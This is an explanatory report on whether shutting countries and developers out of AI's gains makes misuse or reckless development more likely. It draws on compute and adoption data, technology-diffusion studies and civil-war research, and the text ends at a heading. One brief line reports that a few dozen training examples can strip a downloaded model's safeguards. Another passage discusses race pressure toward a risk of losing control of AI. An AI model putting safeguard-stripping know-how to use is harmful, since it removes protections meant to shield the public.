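# Does shutting countries and developers out of AI's economic gains make misuse and reckless development more likely?

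## What the claim says and how it can be tested

AI governance is the set of laws, treaties, company policies and technical controls that governments and developers use to try to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from doing harm. Much of it concerns who gets the technology. For example, the United States restricts sales of advanced chips, and companies choose which countries their products will serve. The literature on benefit sharing, by contrast, discusses deliberate efforts to widen international access to AI resources, AI systems or AI income. Some advocates of sharing appeal only to fairness. Others also predict that people and states excluded from AI's gains will be more likely to attack others with AI, or to build it carelessly to catch up.

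AI's economic gains are concentrated in a few hands. *AI explained* (Dickinson, 2026) summarizes the first report of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, a group of forty experts from every region of the world. According to the summary, the United States has around three-quarters of the computing power behind the leading AI supercomputers, and China has around 15 per cent. Criminals already use AI for cyberattacks and fraud. Dickinson discusses these problems separately, without linking them. Whether this concentration makes misuse more likely is an empirical question, but it is hard to test because nobody has yet observed a country go decades without advanced AI that its neighbours have.

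### Who makes the claim

Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) state the claim most clearly in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. They argue that sharing AI's benefits could make states less inclined to race by "reducing the perceived costs of 'losing' the race". A government that trails the leaders and believes the winner will take everything has reason to run development risks it would otherwise refuse. If the leading states credibly promise it some of the profits and useful technology, it may do better by cutting its own AI spending and collecting its share. This depends heavily on the promise being credible, since a promise that the leader can drop after winning changes little.

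Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) reach a similar conclusion in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. They describe a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would buy or develop advanced AI and supply it to members. Such legitimate access could "reduce geopolitical instability amidst fierce AI competition among states", partly because falling behind would matter less. They open that passage with the words "More speculatively", and the caution is fair, since both groups reason from incentives on this point and neither gives an example of sharing easing a past rivalry.

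Looser versions of the claim are common. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, wrote that without enough infrastructure AI would become "a very limited resource that wars get fought over", as quoted in Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024). Farge, reporting for Reuters in December 2025, quoted Philip Schellekens, an economist at the UN Development Programme, who expected rising inequality between countries to spill over into "the security agenda" and into migration. When the UN Security Council debated AI in September 2025, developing countries repeatedly raised the fear of being left behind, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*. The debate is good evidence that they have this fear, but it doesn't show how governments act on it.

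Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, proposes a different mechanism involving open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Gomes argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative pushes people towards smuggled chips, unmonitored local software and providers outside Western regulation. In this account, people need not feel wronged to turn to unmonitored use; they only need to want a tool they cannot get openly.

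In its strongest form, the claim is that a larger share of AI's inputs, systems or income would make a given state, developer or person less likely to misuse AI or build it recklessly. It also holds that this effect would outweigh any extra power to do harm that came with the share.

Much of the case for sharing AI's economic gains would hold even if exclusion did not make misuse or reckless development more likely. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) defend a universal claim to benefit from advanced technology on five moral grounds, including human rights and the luck of where a person is born. None of these grounds depends on whether excluded people pose a danger.

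### Excluded from what, and with what result

Exclusion means that policy, price or lack of infrastructure keeps a country or developer from obtaining AI inputs, AI systems or income from AI that others obtain. Dennis and colleagues divide the AI value chain into the same three parts, and in practice a country or developer can have access to one part but not another.

The inputs a developer needs to make AI are data, skilled people and, above all, compute, the computing power that trains and runs models. Governments withhold these inputs mainly through export controls, which require government permission before goods, software or know-how can go to foreigners.

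Systems are the finished products, and the most important here are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Price as well as law can shut people out of them. Dennis and colleagues calculated that, at the start of 2025, moderate use of one leading model through its programming interface cost about $18 a month, or roughly 9 per cent of monthly GDP per head in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia, though prices were falling fast. Exclusion from systems is also a matter of degree. *Agentic Inequality* (2025), a paper on AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, predicts broad access to basic systems but continued inequality in the most valuable uses.

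Income is the money earned from AI. The UN panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026) put the annualized revenue of five AI companies at $73 billion, and two American firms, Anthropic and OpenAI, accounted for about $72 billion of it. A country whose citizens use American chatbots every day may receive none of that revenue.

A single label such as "shut out" fits China poorly. In January 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, the best-known American systems, were unavailable there, but Chinese companies were building advanced models of their own and earning income from them.

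It also matters who is excluded, because states, developers and individuals can do different kinds of harm. A state can wage war or run a national AI programme, and a developer can release a model early. Someone who has lost a job can't do these things but can commit fraud, and Dennis and colleagues worry that automation could bring unemployment, political polarisation and "antisocial behaviours". Findings about unemployed young men can't be applied to governments without an argument for why they should apply.

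Misuse is the use of AI to commit crime, attack others or cause mass harm. Reckless development is building or releasing AI with less safety work than the developer would choose without pressure to catch up. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials could "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" if lagging behind a rival seemed unacceptable. But the presumed rivals in that paper are the United States and China, the two best-supplied countries in the world. Leaders also fear falling behind, and sharing AI's gains with everyone else would not obviously remove that fear. The paper also cites a 2020 count of 72 programmes, in 37 countries, that aimed at human-level general AI. Several belonged to people who dismissed safety concerns and would probably skip the safety work whatever their income.

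### The five links

For exclusion to cause these outcomes, and for inclusion to prevent them, five things have to be true:

1. Exclusion occurs, and lasts long enough to matter.
2. The excluded resent it or lose lawful alternatives because of it.
3. They have the means to do harm.
4. They respond with attack or haste, and not with imitation, adaptation or acquiescence.
5. Inclusion would weaken the motive more than it strengthens the means.

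A chain of five links is less likely to hold than it looks. If each link had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all five hold would be only about one in three.

Two rival explanations of violence apply to the second link. The grievance explanation is that people fight because others have wronged them or left them out. The grievance often comes from relative deprivation, the gap between what people have and what they believe they are entitled to, so a group can grow angrier even as it gets richer. Grievances can also come from inequality between ethnic groups or regions rather than between individuals, which scholars call horizontal inequality. The opportunity explanation, often called "greed", is that people fight where fighting is profitable and feasible. It relies on the idea of opportunity cost, the lawful income a person gives up by turning to violence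 or crime. Someone who could earn $300 a month from lawful work gives up much less by joining a fraud ring than someone who could earn $3,000.

The two accounts imply different remedies. If opportunity matters most, jobs, income and better policing should reduce harm even among people who stay resentful. If grievance matters most, a payment that leaves its recipients dependent may achieve little, because a government could receive its share and still feel shut out. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, note that "sharing" may itself mirror dependency, and that past schemes in global health and outer space rarely corrected imbalances of power.

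The third link is in tension with the second, because the poverty that creates a motive also tends to leave people without the means. A country without chips or engineers is unlikely to build a frontier model in haste, but misuse is easier. Gomes cites findings by the UK AI Security Institute that a few dozen training examples can strip the safeguards from a model within minutes, so a person with modest hardware could misuse a downloaded model.

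At the fourth link, excluded countries have many options besides attack. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy and two co-authors, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) lists what governments outside the leading pair are trying. Some build national models or want to pool resources, some look for a chokepoint in the supply chain that would give them leverage, and others bet on faster adoption. Many have made no serious move. The UN panel explicitly recommended adaptation in November 2026. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reported that countries can use existing systems, adapt open-weight models or build narrower ones for specific tasks. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh retell an older case to make a moral point, but it is also relevant here. The Chamberlen family of London surgeons kept their obstetric forceps secret for more than three generations, and a terrible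 number of people died as a result. The secrecy stopped working after the Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn independently invented a similar device and published it in 1723. One anecdote proves nothing, but it illustrates how people who are shut out of a technology often develop their own version.

Even where exclusion and dangerous behaviour occur together, the behaviour may have caused the exclusion, which is called reverse causation. North Korea, Iran, Russia and Syria were among the countries without access to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in January 2025, and all four had been under sanctions for years before those products existed. Anyone who compared excluded countries with included ones would therefore find the excluded ones more hostile, even if exclusion had no effect on anyone's behaviour.

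### Weighing motive against means

The fifth link is a comparison of sizes, and it needs numbers. AI is a dual-use technology, one that serves both civilian and harmful or military purposes, so the access that gives people a reason to behave may also make them more dangerous. Dennis and colleagues concede that the resulting harms "could even be large enough to outweigh the international benefits entirely". The formula below comes from none of the works discussed so far. It is bookkeeping, a way to keep the two effects apart:

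**expected harm = number of actors × chance that each tries × harm per attempt**

If 1,000 actors each have a 1 per cent chance of attempting an attack in a given year, and each attempt does $1 million of damage, expected harm is $10 million. Suppose that including these actors in AI's economic gains cuts the chance of an attempt by 30 per cent but raises the harm per attempt by 50 per cent, because they now have better tools. Expected harm then rises by 5 per cent to $10.5 million (0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05), even though there are fewer attempts. With a 30 per cent fall in attempts, expected harm falls only if harm per attempt rises by less than about 43 per cent (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43). If attempts halved, harm per attempt could double without raising expected harm.

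An average may also not show which attackers stop. For example, 100 attackers might each make one attempt, with 99 doing one unit of harm each and one doing 901, for a total of 1,000. If a better income persuades 30 of the less harmful attackers to quit, attempts fall by 30 per cent but harm falls by only 3 per cent. This may be the more serious difficulty for catastrophic misuse, since the one actor who does most of the harm may not care about income.

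What gets shared also matters, because it affects the harm per attempt in the formula. Dennis and colleagues attribute the extra danger to sharing that widens access to capable systems or to the means of building them. Sharing money should raise the harm per attempt less, although a government can spend money on chips. In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) try to limit that harm by combining redistribution and technology transfer with the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities.

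For reckless development, an "attempt" is a hasty project. Sharing inputs may increase the number of developers at the frontier, and in some formal models of racing it leads a lagging developer to join a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. More developers can mean more danger even if the average one is no less careful, because the least cautious may determine the outcome for everyone.

### Where the evidence comes from

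No one can yet use AI to test every step from exclusion to misuse and reckless development, because the excluded countries and developers have had so little time to react. Older cases of exclusion have had more time to show effects, and each provides better evidence for some steps than for others.

| Evidence | What it tests |
|---|---|
| The spread of AI and of earlier technologies | Link 1: how wide the gaps are and how long they last |
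| Civil wars | Links 2 and 3: grievance against opportunity, across many countries |
| Terrorism and cybercrime | Links 2 to 4, for individuals and small groups |
| Sanctions on Japan in 1941 and North Korea since 2006 | Link 4, for states under severe pressure |
| The nuclear bargain: civilian technology in return for restraint | Link 5, over decades |
| US chip controls on China since 2022 | Link 4, for developers: haste, imitation or adaptation |
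| The June 2026 order on two frontier models | Links 1, 2 and 4, over a short period |
| Proposals to share AI's benefits | Link 5, for AI itself |

Japan and North Korea need particular care as examples because both are famous for how badly things went. Fewer historians study embargoes that ended in complaints and workarounds, so a list of well-known cases will make exclusion look dangerous whether or not it is.

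Reverse causation is much less of a worry with the June 2026 order than with North Korea. Winter-Levy recounts that less than two weeks after Anthropic announced wider access to its Mythos model for institutions in fifteen partner countries, the US government told the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and Fable. The government later lifted the restriction. Allies lost access along with every other country, so their own conduct is very unlikely to explain the loss.

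## How unevenly AI's gains are spreading, compared with earlier technologies

How much exclusion from AI there is, and how long it lasts, depends on the part of the value chain. AI use is spreading quickly almost everywhere, but the computers behind it and the income from it are still mostly in one country.

### Who uses AI

The broadest figures on use come from Microsoft, whose *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that 17.8 per cent of the world's people aged 15 to 64 used a generative AI product, such as a chatbot, in the first quarter of 2026. IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) gives Microsoft's second-quarter figure as 18.8 per cent. Microsoft also compares the Global North, broadly the richer countries, with the Global South. The last column below divides one share by the other.

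| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North ÷ South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes the gap in AI use between North and South as widening, and it is in percentage points. But the ratio has hardly changed, because use in the South is growing at nearly the same proportional rate from a lower base. If the South kept adding 0.8 points a quarter, as it did in the spring of 2026, it would reach the North's present level in about four years, though the North's level would presumably have risen by then.

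Microsoft's world averages imply that about four-fifths of working-age people live in the South, so roughly two-thirds of AI users live there despite the lower rate of use. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) also describes an increasingly global user base.

Microsoft bases these estimates on data from its own products, adjusted for differences in devices and internet access, so they are probably least reliable where few people use its software. The measure also counts someone who tried a chatbot once in the period the same as someone who works with one all day.

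Countries that build the technology don't necessarily rank highest. In the first quarter of 2026, the United Arab Emirates led with 70.1 per cent, ahead of Singapore and Norway. The United States came 21st with 31.3 per cent.

### Where the compute is

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, uses customs records to estimate where AI chips end up. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States, about 10 per cent to China (including the chips China makes itself), and around 18 per cent to the rest of the world. Per person, the United States has roughly 75 times as much compute as the countries outside the US and China, including those in Europe and Japan.

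The poorest countries have almost none of the world's computing capacity. The World Bank found that in June 2025 high-income countries had 77 per cent of the capacity of co-location data centres, which rent space to outside firms, while low-income countries had less than 0.1 per cent. Middle-income countries other than China and India have 48 per cent of the world's population but only 1 per cent of the computing capacity in a list of 500 high-performance systems.

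A small share of a fast-growing total can still be a lot of compute. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts world capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, after growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022. If countries outside the two leading countries hold 18 per cent of that, they have the equivalent of about 3 million chips, which is more than the roughly 1.6 million the whole world would have had two years earlier at that growth rate.

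Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, asked where an ordinary developer could rent compute. They went through the websites and customer interfaces of six large cloud companies, three American and three Chinese, in October 2023. For each "cloud region", a cluster of linked data centres near a named city, they noted which graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work) a customer could choose. They then sorted countries into three groups:

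- **Compute North** countries host chips powerful enough to be relevant for training models.
- **Compute South** countries host older chips, more useful for running models that already exist.
- **Compute Desert** countries host no public cloud compute for AI at all.

The six companies had 187 cloud regions in 39 countries, and only 30 of those countries had any GPUs. Seventeen had Nvidia's A100, launched in 2020, and India was the only one of these below upper-middle income. The other thirteen had nothing newer than the V100, from 2017. They included South Africa, the only African country with GPUs. Eight of the nine regions with the H100, then the newest chip, were in the United States.

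China had more GPU regions than the United States, 27 to 22, but a count of regions doesn't measure how many chips they contain. The cloud companies keep their chip numbers secret, though the ten experts whom Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed generally expected American regions to have more chips of any given type. The census also left out private clusters and Google's own AI chips. A later count by the same three researchers, summarized in The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*, found specialized AI data centres in 32 countries and virtually none in more than 150.

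Not every country without the best chips is excluded, however. Switzerland and Taiwan were among the thirteen countries with only V100s, yet a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. The United Arab Emirates and Norway, first and third in AI use in early 2026, had no public cloud GPUs in the 2023 census. Developers can rent machines abroad, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) likewise cautions that a supercomputer's location does not necessarily determine who uses it. Local compute matters more to a government that wants to enforce its own rules on AI, or that fears another government will cut it off.

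### Who earns the income

Revenue is more concentrated than compute. Anthropic and OpenAI took nearly all the revenue in the UN panel's count of five AI companies. China has a tenth of the compute and some of the best engineers in the world, but Epoch AI estimates that its six leading AI firms earn only about 10 per cent as much AI revenue as those two.

Ownership of AI compute is also becoming more concentrated. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 63 per cent of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71 per cent at the end of 2025. The World Bank estimates that the United States supplies 87 per cent of global cloud computing exports, so when a start-up in Nairobi rents compute, much of the money probably leaves Kenya. The biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in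 2026, out of almost $1 trillion worldwide, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

AI companies' revenue doesn't include all the gains to their users, such as a clinic that sees more patients with the help of a chatbot. Estimates of these gains vary enormously. Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters report, cites an International Monetary Fund forecast that AI could add about 4 per cent to Sub-Saharan Africa's economy over a decade, or some 0.4 per cent a year. It also cites the World Bank's view that AI could give developing countries a century's worth of development within a decade if they fix their gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills. The two forecasts measure different things, but the gap between them suggests that nobody knows how much users in poor countries will gain.

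### Blocked by policy, or by missing power, internet and skills

Some people lack AI because a government or company denies them access. In January 2025, the main American chatbots were unavailable in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Syria, which together have about 1.7 billion people. Other countries were also unserved, and each company draws up its own list. Chip controls also restrict access to the hardware AI needs, mainly for China. The widest exclusion by policy came in June 2026, when the US temporarily banned foreign access to Mythos and Fable.

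Far more people lack what they would need to use any AI system. Microsoft reports the following shares of the population:

| | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Has electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% |
| Uses the internet | 90.1% | 65.7% |
| Has basic digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% |
| Uses generative AI | 27.5% | 15.4% |

Applied to a world population of 8.2 billion, these shares mean that about 2.4 billion people are offline and another 1.5 billion are online without basic digital skills. Together they number nearly 4 billion, more than twice the population of the five blocked countries. China, which has advanced models of its own, accounts for 1.4 billion of the people in those countries. Without China, missing infrastructure and skills affect more than ten times as many people as the blocks do. The estimate is rough, since some people face both barriers and the shares come from different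 years, but no plausible correction would show the blocks affecting more people.

The same figures suggest that most of the North–South gap comes from differences in electricity, internet access and digital skills. Among people with digital skills, about 39 per cent use AI in the North and 32 per cent in the South. If skilled people in the South used it at the northern rate, overall use there would rise only from 15.4 to about 19 per cent, leaving most of the gap. A programme that provided free access to models without improving electricity, internet access or skills would therefore close only a small part of it.

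The effect of price on access is harder to measure. ChatGPT has a free plan, so price stops few people who are already online from using AI for basic tasks. Price matters more to developers, who pay for each request, and to anyone who wants the most capable systems for long tasks.

Policies that restrict a country's access to AI also prevent less use than they appear to. Iran and Russia were both among the fifteen economies where AI use grew fastest after the first half of 2025. The share of people using AI rose by 31 per cent in Iran and 25 per cent in Russia, compared with 18 per cent worldwide. Microsoft doesn't say which products these people used. Some may have used Chinese services or models they had downloaded, and others may have disguised their location to reach American services.

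Exclusion by policy and exclusion through poor infrastructure affect very different people. Someone without electricity or internet cannot misuse AI directly, although they may lose income to it or resent those who have it. Russia, Iran and North Korea, which are excluded by policy, have engineers and armed forces, so they have more means to do harm. Evidence that exclusion by policy provokes states would therefore be of little use for judging how the billions of people who are offline might react.

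### What happened with earlier technologies

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Comin and Hobijn measured how long 15 earlier technologies took to spread, using data from 166 countries over two centuries. Few countries recorded when a technology first arrived, so Comin and Hobijn estimated the date from the amount in use each year, such as the number of telephones or the tonnage of steamships.

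Their model predicts that a technology's growth curve has the same basic shape in every country. The curve shifts to the right if a country starts late, and down if it uses less of the technology at every stage. The shift to the right gives the **adoption lag**, the number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival in the country.

Technologies took an average of 45 years to reach a country, but newer ones arrived much sooner. Steamships and motorships took more than a century on average, and personal computers took about 14 years. Comin and Hobijn calculated that differences in adoption explain at least a quarter of the differences in income per head between countries.

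In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2018) also measured the downward shift, using data on 25 technologies. They found that poor countries' adoption lags have become more like those of rich countries, but the gap in how intensively people use a technology once it has arrived has grown. For example, two countries might get the telephone in the same decade, but one might still have fifty telephones per hundred people when the other has two. They attribute much of the growth in income gaps between countries to slow arrival in the nineteenth century and to low intensity of use in the twentieth.

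AI looks like an extreme case of the recent pattern. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and about three and a half years later one working-age person in six in the Global South was using generative AI. The adoption lag for chatbots has been close to zero in most countries, mainly because people already had phones and internet connections. If the twentieth century is a guide, the lasting gap will be in intensity of use, meaning how many hours people use AI, for what work and with how capable a system. Microsoft's figures for the share of people using AI capture little of this. Hardware has spread more slowly, and the thirteen countries with only V100s in 2023 were offering six-year-old chips.

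Neither study covered conflict, but the 45-year average is relevant to it. For most of the past two centuries, most countries went decades without technologies that others already had. If that alone made states dangerous, most states would have been dangerous. Anyone who expects AI to be different has to explain why, perhaps because it spreads faster, matters more to military power or makes the gap more visible to countries that are behind.

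### Will falling prices close the gap?

One view is that markets will spread AI without any special effort to share it, and the best evidence for this is falling prices. Gomes cites a Stanford estimate that the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Epoch AI, which he also cites, found that prices for a fixed level of performance have fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Even the slowest of these rates would cut the cost of moderate use in Ethiopia from 17 per cent of monthly GDP per head to below 2 per cent within a year.

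Open-weight models also help because the smaller ones run on ordinary servers, and small models are improving. According to Stanford HAI, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Language is also becoming less of a barrier. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored about 50 per cent on a Japanese version of a standard knowledge test, 20 points below its English score. The later GPT-4o scored about 80 per cent, 9 points below its English score. Microsoft links such gains to Japan's recent jump in AI use. The timing fits, but new national policies also took effect there.

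The opposing view is that making AI cheaper to use doesn't close the important gaps between countries. Gomes points out that prices have fallen most for running models that someone else has already trained. A country that can afford to run a foreign model still cannot train its own. It now depends on foreign platforms instead of foreign hardware, and its data may pass through those platforms. Training remains extremely concentrated. Poleg sorted Epoch AI's database of notable models by country and found that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models.

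Grigorian (2026) argues in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* that high public debt leaves most developing countries little room for costly AI industrial policy. He thinks they can still put existing AI to productive use if they improve governance and the conditions for business. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *World Bank warns developing countries have narrow window to embrace AI* that the World Bank has also urged low-income economies to adopt AI soon.

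Both views are partly right. Falling prices are spreading basic use of AI, and will probably continue to do so without any sharing agreement, at least among people who are online. There is no evidence in the figures that falling prices are also spreading training capacity or profits. And when the price of a fixed level of performance falls, users get last year's quality for less, but the newest systems can stay expensive.

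Whether exclusion makes misuse and reckless development more likely depends partly on which of AI's gains people care about. Someone who mainly wants a useful tool will soon have one, but a government that objects to depending on foreign companies may object more as its citizens come to rely on those companies.

### What developing countries asked for in 2026

Governments' statements at the UN meetings in New York in September 2026 give some idea of their priorities on AI. Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, who chaired the debate, said that 128 delegations had raised AI, compared with five in 2022. Dunya News reports that leaders from Africa, Asia and Latin America mainly called for a greater role in writing the rules.

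Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, made the clearest statement at a Security Council session, saying that developing countries could not be reduced to "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" and should not simply receive standards they had little part in writing. She also warned against repeating the economic imbalances of earlier decades. Rahman asked who designs the technology, who benefits, who bears the risks and who answers for the harm. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, also wanted developing countries to have an equal voice.

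These demands were mainly for a voice in governance and secondarily for development. Although the meetings followed several AI safety breaches and one session was in the Security Council, none of the ministers Reuters quoted warned that countries left out of AI would turn to attacks or cut corners to catch up. An economist at the UN Development Programme did give that kind of warning in Reuters' coverage in December 2025.

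This is weak evidence against the claim, because a news report quotes only a few speeches and few foreign ministers would say at the UN that their country might become dangerous. The speeches are better evidence of what would satisfy these governments. Wagner complained about being only a user, so cheaper chatbots would not address the complaint, and a share of the profits would address only part of it.

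## Civil wars: do poverty and exclusion start them?

Most of the statistical evidence on whether poor or excluded people turn to violence comes from civil wars. More than a hundred have broken out since 1945, enough for researchers to compare the countries that had one with the many that did not. Scholars debate whether opportunity or grievance better explains these wars, a debate they call "greed versus grievance". Early studies found strong evidence against the grievance explanation. Later studies supported part of it, but the evidence is stronger for exclusion from political power than for poverty.

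### What predicted war in the first studies

Collier and Hoeffler (2004), in *Greed and grievance in civil war*, divided the years 1960 to 1999 into five-year periods for 161 countries and asked what distinguished the periods in which a civil war began. A conflict counted as a civil war if fighting killed at least 1,000 people a year and each side suffered at least 5 per cent of the deaths. They found 79 such wars, though gaps in the economic data left only about 50 for the main analysis.

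Collier and Hoeffler could not directly observe rebels' motives across 161 countries, so they used indirect measures of opportunity and grievance. Their measures of opportunity included exports of primary commodities (raw materials and farm products), which rebels can extort, and mountains, where rebels can hide. They also included income per head, economic growth and boys' enrolment in secondary school, because young men with poor prospects give up less by joining a rebel army. To support this reasoning, they cited the Russian civil war, in which peasant soldiers deserted ten times as often in summer as in winter, because the harvest made their labour worth more at home. Their measures of grievance were ethnic and religious division, lack of democracy, and inequality of income and land.

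The averages differed as follows:

| | Episodes in which a war began | Peaceful episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Income per head | $1,645 | $4,219 |
| Boys in secondary school | 30% | 44% |
| Annual growth over the previous five years | −0.2% | 1.7% |
| Democracy score (0 to 10) | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| Ethnic diversity (0 to 100) | 53 | 39 |
| Income inequality (Gini coefficient, 0 to 1) | 0.410 | 0.406 |

Countries on the verge of civil war were poorer than others, but they were also less democratic and more ethnically divided. To separate these factors, Collier and Hoeffler used regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. The economic factors were still associated with war, but most of the grievance measures were not.

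A country with average values on every factor had an 11.5 per cent risk of a new civil war within five years. If boys' secondary school enrolment was ten percentage points higher, the risk was 8.6 per cent. An extra percentage point of annual economic growth lowered the risk from 11.5 to 10.4 per cent. The risk peaked at about 22 per cent where primary commodity exports were a third of the economy, and was only about 1 per cent where there were none. The only grievance measure that remained a predictor was ethnic dominance, where the largest ethnic group makes up between 45 and 90 per cent of the population, which nearly doubled the risk.

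An earlier version of the study, Collier and Hoeffler (2002), *Greed and grievance in civil wars*, concluded that "greed considerably outperforms grievance". In the more careful 2004 version, a formal test could not reject either explanation in favour of the other, although adding the grievance measures to the opportunity measures barely improved the predictions. Collier and Hoeffler accept that rebels may be sincerely aggrieved, but argue that if every society contains aggrieved people, grievance cannot explain why only some societies have wars.

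Income inequality made no measurable difference. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has all of it, was almost the same before wars as in peaceful episodes. Collier and Hoeffler used this result to defend their reading of poverty. They reasoned that if people rebelled in protest at being poor, rebellion should be more common in very unequal countries, but they found that it was not more common there.

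### Cheap recruits or weak police?

Fearon and Laitin (2003), in *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War*, compiled a longer list, of 127 civil wars between 1945 and 1999, partly because they counted conflicts that killed 1,000 people in total rather than 1,000 each year. They too found that poverty predicts war. A country with $1,000 less income per head (in 1985 dollars) had 41 per cent higher odds of a new war in a given year. Over a decade, a country with an income of $573 per head had an 18 per cent chance of a new war, compared with 11 per cent at $1,995 and 1 per cent at $9,505.

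Ethnic diversity no longer predicted civil war once income was taken into account. Inequality, lack of democracy and discrimination against minority languages or religions did not predict war either.

But Fearon and Laitin think low national income is linked to civil war mainly because it marks a state that cannot police its countryside. Most of these wars were insurgencies, fought by small bands of lightly armed guerrillas from rural bases. As few as 500 to 2,000 active fighters can keep a destructive war going if the army can't find them. A weak army that can't pick out the rebels tends to punish whole villages, which drives people to the rebel side. Other signs of state weakness fit this account. In a country's first two years of independence, the odds of war were about five times as high as in other years, and mountainous countries had roughly twice the risk of flat ones.

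Fearon and Laitin also tested whether low income predicts civil war mainly because it makes rebels cheaper to recruit. If so, boys' schooling and the share of young men in the population should predict war about as well as income does. Both did worse, which they call consistent with their view but not definitive.

Poor countries may therefore have more wars because recruits are cheap, because the police and army are weak, or because people are angry about being poor. If weak states are the main cause, extra household income from AI may do little to prevent war unless the government also becomes more competent. Collier and Hoeffler admit that low income fits the grievance explanation as well as their own, and their main argument against grievance is that they found no effect of inequality.

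Poor countries may also differ from rich ones in some other way that causes war. Comparing each country only with itself at other times rules out permanent differences, such as geography and colonial history. When Collier and Hoeffler did this, schooling and growth were no longer significant, though only 44 wars remained in the test. Fearon and Laitin's result for income held when they measured proportional changes in income, but not changes in dollars.

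They also report that new civil wars broke out at much the same rate from 1950 to 1999, even though income in the median country roughly doubled. By their estimates, that growth should have cut the odds of war by about 35 per cent. They suggest that cheaper small arms, the spread of guerrilla know-how or growing inequality between countries may have offset the effect of higher incomes, but describe these as conjectures.

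### Why exclusion may matter when inequality does not

Critics replied that the Gini coefficient measures the wrong kind of inequality. Two countries can have the same Gini coefficient but differ in who is poor. In one, every ethnic group contains rich and poor people. In the other, nearly all the poor belong to one group, which has its own leaders, language and territory, and can see that another group runs the government. The second country seems much more likely to have a rebellion. Østby (2008), in *Polarization, Horizontal Inequalities and Violent Civil Conflict*, made this case for measuring inequality between groups, or horizontal inequality, instead. Buhaug, Cederman and Gleditsch (2014), in *Square Pegs in Round Holes*, likewise argued that the Gini coefficient and the usual indices of ethnic diversity do not capture political exclusion.

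*Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?* (Cederman, Wimmer and Min, 2010) measured that exclusion directly. It used a data set in which country experts judged whether each ethnic group held power in its country's central government alone, shared it or had none, for every year from 1946 to 2005. The paper then linked 124 ethnic conflicts to the groups in whose name rebels fought. A conflict counted if it caused at least 25 battle deaths in a year, far below the usual threshold for a civil war.

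Excluded groups started a conflict in 0.66 per cent of years, twice the rate of 0.33 per cent for groups that shared power. Counting groups that ruled alone alongside those that shared power lowers the second rate to 0.23 per cent and raises the ratio to nearly three to one, but this overstates the difference because groups that ruled alone could not, by definition, rebel against themselves. After the regression accounts for group size, national income and earlier conflicts, the odds of starting a conflict are about three times as high for excluded groups as for groups that shared power.

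The kind of exclusion mattered too:

| Group's position | New conflicts per 1,000 years of observation |
|---|---|
| Senior partner in government | 3.1 |
| Junior partner in government | 3.4 |
| No central power, but some regional power | 2.4 |
| No power at either level | 6.0 |
| Active discrimination by the state | 9.3 |

Groups with regional power but no say in central government were no more likely to rebel than groups that shared power at the centre. Separatists who had already declared their territory independent rebelled at a far higher rate, but they had in effect excluded themselves. Some regional autonomy may therefore be enough to keep many groups from fighting, although governments may grant autonomy mainly to groups they consider safe.

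Losing power had an even larger effect than lacking it. A group that had lost power in the previous two years was 5.3 times as likely to start a conflict as an included group. This fits the idea of relative deprivation, since people who have recently held power probably feel more entitled to it than people who never had it.

These are large relative effects on a small risk. Exclusion makes violence more likely, but at 0.66 per cent a year, about 94 of every 100 excluded groups would go a decade without starting a conflict.

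### Poor groups and rich groups

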